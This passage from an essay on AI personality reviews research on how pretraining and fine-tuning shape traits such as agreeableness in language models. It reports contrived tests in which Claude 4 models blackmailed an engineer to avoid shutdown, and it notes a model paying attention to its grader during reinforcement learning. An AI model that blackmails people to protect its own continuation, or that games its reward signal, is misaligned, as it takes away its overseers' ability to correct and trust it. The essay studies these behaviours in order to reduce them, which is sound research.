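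The amount of training also matters. About 35 updates were enough for Gemma because the pairs all pushed in the same direction. When the pairs contrast less, a trait might shift noticeably only over a long run, and o3's attention to the grader grew as reinforcement learning continued. A short DPO stage could therefore leave agreeableness unchanged when a longer one would shift it.

Longer training can also make the resulting personality depend more on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen chat model for 600 steps on rewards it chose itself. The 60 runs differed in random seed and in which of two questions was used to ask for the reward. They produced, among others, a blissful character, a Party loyalist and a model that claimed human-like feelings. This is an extreme case, because no outside standard constrained the rewards. Still, some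 of the difference between Tulu 2 and Zephyr after DPO could be due to chance.

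## How much of the profile is already in the base model?

Two of the base models that Lee and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, were already almost as agreeable as finished assistants. They scored above 70 for agreeableness on TRAIT, while Llama 2 7B and the first OLMo scored in the fifties. The difference must come from pretraining or from how well each model handles the test.

### Could the low scorers follow the questions?

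A model that guesses on TRAIT scores about 50 on every trait, so we can use the other traits to check whether the low scorers were guessing. Suppose that Llama 2 and OLMo had the same leanings as Llama 3 8B but understood only some of the items and guessed on the rest. Then this fraction should be about the same for every trait:

share understood = (model's score − 50) / (Llama 3's score − 50)

| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Share | OLMo 7B | Share |
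|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 74.9 | 69.2 | 77% | 56.7 | 27% |
| Conscientiousness | 86.2 | 75.6 | 71% | 60.2 | 28% |
| Neuroticism | 21.7 | 33.9 | 57% | 40.2 | 35% |
| Agreeableness | 71.5 | 53.2 | 15% | 55.7 | 27% |
| Dark Triad average | 18.4 | 44.3 | 18% | 54.8 | None |

The table leaves out extraversion because Llama 3's score of 48.4 is too close to 50 for the calculation to work.

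OLMo's four Big Five shares are all around 30%, which is what we would expect from a model with ordinary leanings that guessed most of the time. Only its Dark Triad average doesn't fit, because it is on the opposite side of 50 from where such a model would score.

Guessing doesn't explain Llama 2's scores, because the model would have to understand more than 70% of the openness and conscientiousness items but only 15% of the agreeableness items, which have the same format. The low scores also extend to items that aren't subtle. In one psychopathy item, someone wants to destroy a business as payback, and the high options are to hack its systems or spread rumours about it. Llama 2 chose the high option on almost half of the psychopathy items. It seems to have had little default tendency to choose kind answers, so most of the 23-point rise during Tulu 2's SFT was probably a real change in that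 tendency.

### Chatbot text and late additions

Newer base models may have learned an assistant's manner from the web. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and people soon posted many of its replies online. Meta gives September 2022 as the cutoff for Llama 2's pretraining data and March 2023 for Llama 3 8B's, which fits their scores. However, the first OLMo scored low even though its data also runs to early 2023. Guessing could have hidden any effect in that score.

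Llama 3 and Mistral also lean agreeable without a prompt that mentions an assistant. They scored 75.1 and 75.6 with the barest of TRAIT's three templates.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the influence of text about AI more directly. The researchers used a blocklist to find documents about AI, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents. When told in the prompt that it was an AI, the resulting base model had Big Five scores closer to chance than a model trained on the full data. Text about AI therefore seems to give a model some idea of how an AI would answer. But the differences were small, and the filter removed all kinds of discussion of AI, not only chatbot replies.

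Another possibility is that developers add assistant-style data near the end of pretraining, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a similar practice, in which models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. That material included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the test format. Such questions could raise a TRAIT score even if none of them contained friendly language.

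Documents added late in pretraining can also change which answers a model prefers. The researchers wrote documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations, then tested how often base models chose a harmful action over a safe one. Models that saw these documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 9.2% of the time. Models that saw them only in the final 1% of training chose it 0.9% of the time, even though they saw only about a tenth as many of the documents.

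So a modest amount of instruction data could explain a high base score. Nobody outside Mistral AI can check this for Mistral 7B, because the company has not published its training data. If the explanation is right, later SFT should have added little agreeableness, and the score did stay flat during Zephyr's SFT. But it would also have stayed flat if ordinary web text had already made Mistral agreeable.

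### Pretraining supplies many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose more generally that a base model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires predicting how different people speak and act. They propose that later training picks out and refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

The formal version of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. If a warm person would be more likely than a blunt one to write a demonstration, training on it makes the warm character more probable:

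new odds of warm = old odds × R1 × R2 × R3 × …

Each R is how many times more likely a warm character would be than a blunt one to write that demonstration. Suppose a base model starts with odds of 1 to 99 in favour of the warm character, and every R is 2. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the warm character 91% likely.

Weak evidence also accumulates. If R is only 1.01 for each demonstration, a thousand demonstrations multiply the odds by about 21,000. This might explain how the slight surplus of agreeable texts in Tulu 2's demonstrations could have a large effect.

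The formula also suggests why assistants end up closer together than their base models. A base model that starts with ten times the usual odds of being warm is ahead by only three or four demonstrations with an R of 2.

This arithmetic oversimplifies real training, which changes a model in small steps using examples that repeat much of the same evidence. Marks and colleagues think the view of fine-tuning as pure updating on evidence is somewhat too strong. They also don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, that it is the same in every context, or that later training teaches nothing new.

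Some of their best evidence comes from cases where training changes behavior it didn't cover. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states. The training data didn't include the number of states, but a character who uses those bird names probably lives in that period. Training a model to be patient in technical answers could similarly make it patient in emotional conversations.

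There is also evidence from inside the models. According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. The base models have the same direction, and persona vectors similarly appeared early in Olmo 3's pretraining. However, researchers may find it easier to interpret characteristics that survive from pretraining than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

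Behaviour outside chat is mixed. Without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a computer file, the way a base model might. This suggests that the model still predicts text as it did before chat training when nothing in the prompt elicits the Assistant.

But in another test, a user tosses a coin to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 must solve a dice problem or help poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model was close to even over many versions of the test. Later training therefore changed what the model wrote as the user, and didn't only affect which character it plays in the Assistant's replies.

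### A few examples in the prompt

If a base model already contains a helpful character, a prompt should be able to bring it out without further training. Marks and colleagues give an early example from 2021, in which Askell and colleagues put 14 conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got base models to respond like chat assistants by prompting them with an instruction and as few as three example exchanges. On their tests, strong base models prompted this way could match or beat versions that developers had fine-tuned. They also compared the next words that base and tuned models preferred. The models agreed at most positions and differed mainly in style, such as transitions and safety disclaimers.

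The word comparison makes the models look more alike than they are by default. At each position, the base model was continuing a reply that the tuned model had already begun, so it only had to match the tone. We would also expect agreeableness to show in style, since changing a few words can make a blunt reply warm.

The prompting result is also limited because the examples in the prompt are themselves demonstrations, and the base model could imitate their manner without already having a helpful character. Lin and colleagues did not measure Big Five traits, so their work doesn't show that three examples would raise Llama 2's agreeableness from 53 to 76.

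These explanations for the base scores lead to different predictions about a small SFT set:

| Explanation | Likely effect of a few hundred demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The base model can't follow the test | Scores on most traits move away from 50, even if the demonstrations are curt |
| Web text taught it how chatbots talk | A large rise in agreeableness, especially in models with newer data |
| It saw instruction data late in pretraining | Little change, because it has already had similar training |
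| Demonstrations select a character | A large change, including in traits that the demonstrations barely show |

Researchers could test these predictions by training Llama 2, OLMo and Mistral on the same few hundred demonstrations and running TRAIT every few steps. Large, fast changes alone would not confirm persona selection, because a model merely learning the format would also change quickly.

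### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct way to find out what pretraining contributes is to change it and keep later training the same. The researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. In two of them, synthetic documents about AI behaving either well or badly made up about 1% of the training text. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Olmo 3's data. These are the percentages of high-stakes questions on which they chose the harmful action:

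| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| AI documents removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9.2 | 12.4 |

Training on documents about good behaviour lowered the base model's rate by 35 points, and most of that advantage remained after SFT and DPO. SFT and DPO lowered the rate of the model trained on ordinary text by only 4 points. The scores after SFT and DPO are for a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant."

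The base models differed very little on the Big Five, including agreeableness. The added documents about good behaviour lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but SFT and DPO then removed most of the differences in Dark Triad traits. The researchers report no Big Five scores after SFT and DPO, so we don't know whether the small differences in agreeableness survived.

The contrast probably comes from what the later data covered. The safety examples in SFT and DPO dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not with an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers. On those decisions, SFT and DPO did little to replace what the models had learned in pretraining. But every demonstration has a tone, so SFT constantly trains a model in how to treat people. If this is right, the base model's agreeableness should matter much less after SFT than what it learned about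 how AIs act in a crisis.

Some results don't fit the idea that models simply imitate the AIs described in their training data. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour ended up choosing harmful actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Among the base models, the one with the lowest Dark Triad scores was trained on documents about bad behaviour, with other text about AI filtered out. The researchers trained only one model on each data mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

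Specialist text has also had little effect on agreeableness. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) made 11 variants of Llama 3 8B by continuing its pretraining on legal cases, classic literature, medical papers and other material. They gave the models a Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The original model scored 3.07 on agreeableness, and the variants scored between 2.86 and 3.14.

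Wang and colleagues link these differences to the writing each variant was trained on. The variant trained on mathematics was the most agreeable, which they attribute to cooperative phrases such as "we denote". The variant trained on technical forums and code was among the least agreeable.

The data are too weak to support that reading. Individual answers had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5, so if about 200 of the 1,000 statements concern agreeableness, even the largest change, a fall of 0.21, is less than twice its standard error. The scores are also all close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, which is where a model would score if its answers depended little on the statements. The same base model scored 71.5 on TRAIT, so the questionnaire may have missed an agreeable leaning that the model already had.

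### Documents and stories about good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a case where expectations from pretraining seem to have survived assistant training. In contrived tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not covered such situations, and that the models had fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so the trained character may have been partly tied to the name.

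They tried to change those expectations by training on text that resembled pretraining data. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs behaving admirably. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chat. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the gains from training on documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

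In *Alignment Pretraining*, stories had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The researchers suspect that too much of the fiction was plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model couldn't apply the lesson to such different situations. Claude's base models are far more capable, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote some of their stories to explain the characters' reasons and feelings.

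In one set of experiments, training on about 10,000 demonstrations of an assistant passing up a chance to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though the situations closely resembled the tests. When the assistant's replies also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

Persona selection gives a plausible reason. Both a principled assistant and an indifferent one might ignore an opportunity for blackmail, so demonstrations that only show the assistant ignoring it are weak evidence about its character. Demonstrations that explain why blackmail is wrong are much stronger evidence. Warm replies may work the same way, because their wording shows the character's kindness even when the advice is ordinary.

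These experiments measured misconduct, not agreeableness, and a model that refuses to blackmail someone can still sound cold. But they do show that SFT can leave pretraining expectations unchanged in situations its examples don't cover.

### Selected by demonstrations, or set by them?

Scores at the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints can't be used to determine whether demonstrations created an agreeable character or selected one already in the base model, because we would expect the same pattern either way. Giving the base model a prompt that introduces a kind assistant would help only a little. A high score would show that the model can portray an agreeable character, but not that SFT works by eliciting that same character. A low score might mean that the prompt was poor.

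A stronger test would check whether training a model on one trait also raises another. Researchers could train it on demonstrations that are kind but show nothing about conscientiousness, then measure whether it becomes more conscientious too. Persona selection predicts that it will if kind characters in the pretraining text are usually also conscientious. But that would show only that pretraining had linked the two traits, which a model could learn without storing a complete character.

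The more useful question is how much the final score depends on each source. To answer it, researchers would have to vary both the pretraining text and the demonstrations. Here are two sets of invented agreeableness scores after SFT:

| Pretraining text | Demonstrations | If demonstrations dominate | If pretraining limits the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kind | 76 | 76 |
| Ordinary | Rude | 30 | 30 |
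| Few kind characters | Kind | 74 | 58 |
| Few kind characters | Rude | 29 | 28 |

In the column where demonstrations dominate, removing kind characters from pretraining lowers the score by only 2 points, so it would be fair to say that demonstrations set the trait. In the other column, it lowers the score by 18 points, because the same demonstrations of kindness have less in the base model to build on.

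Nobody has run this experiment for agreeableness. The Dark Triad results in *Alignment Pretraining* look more like the column where demonstrations dominate, but the paper changed only the text about AI, not the text about people, and tested the models after both SFT and DPO.
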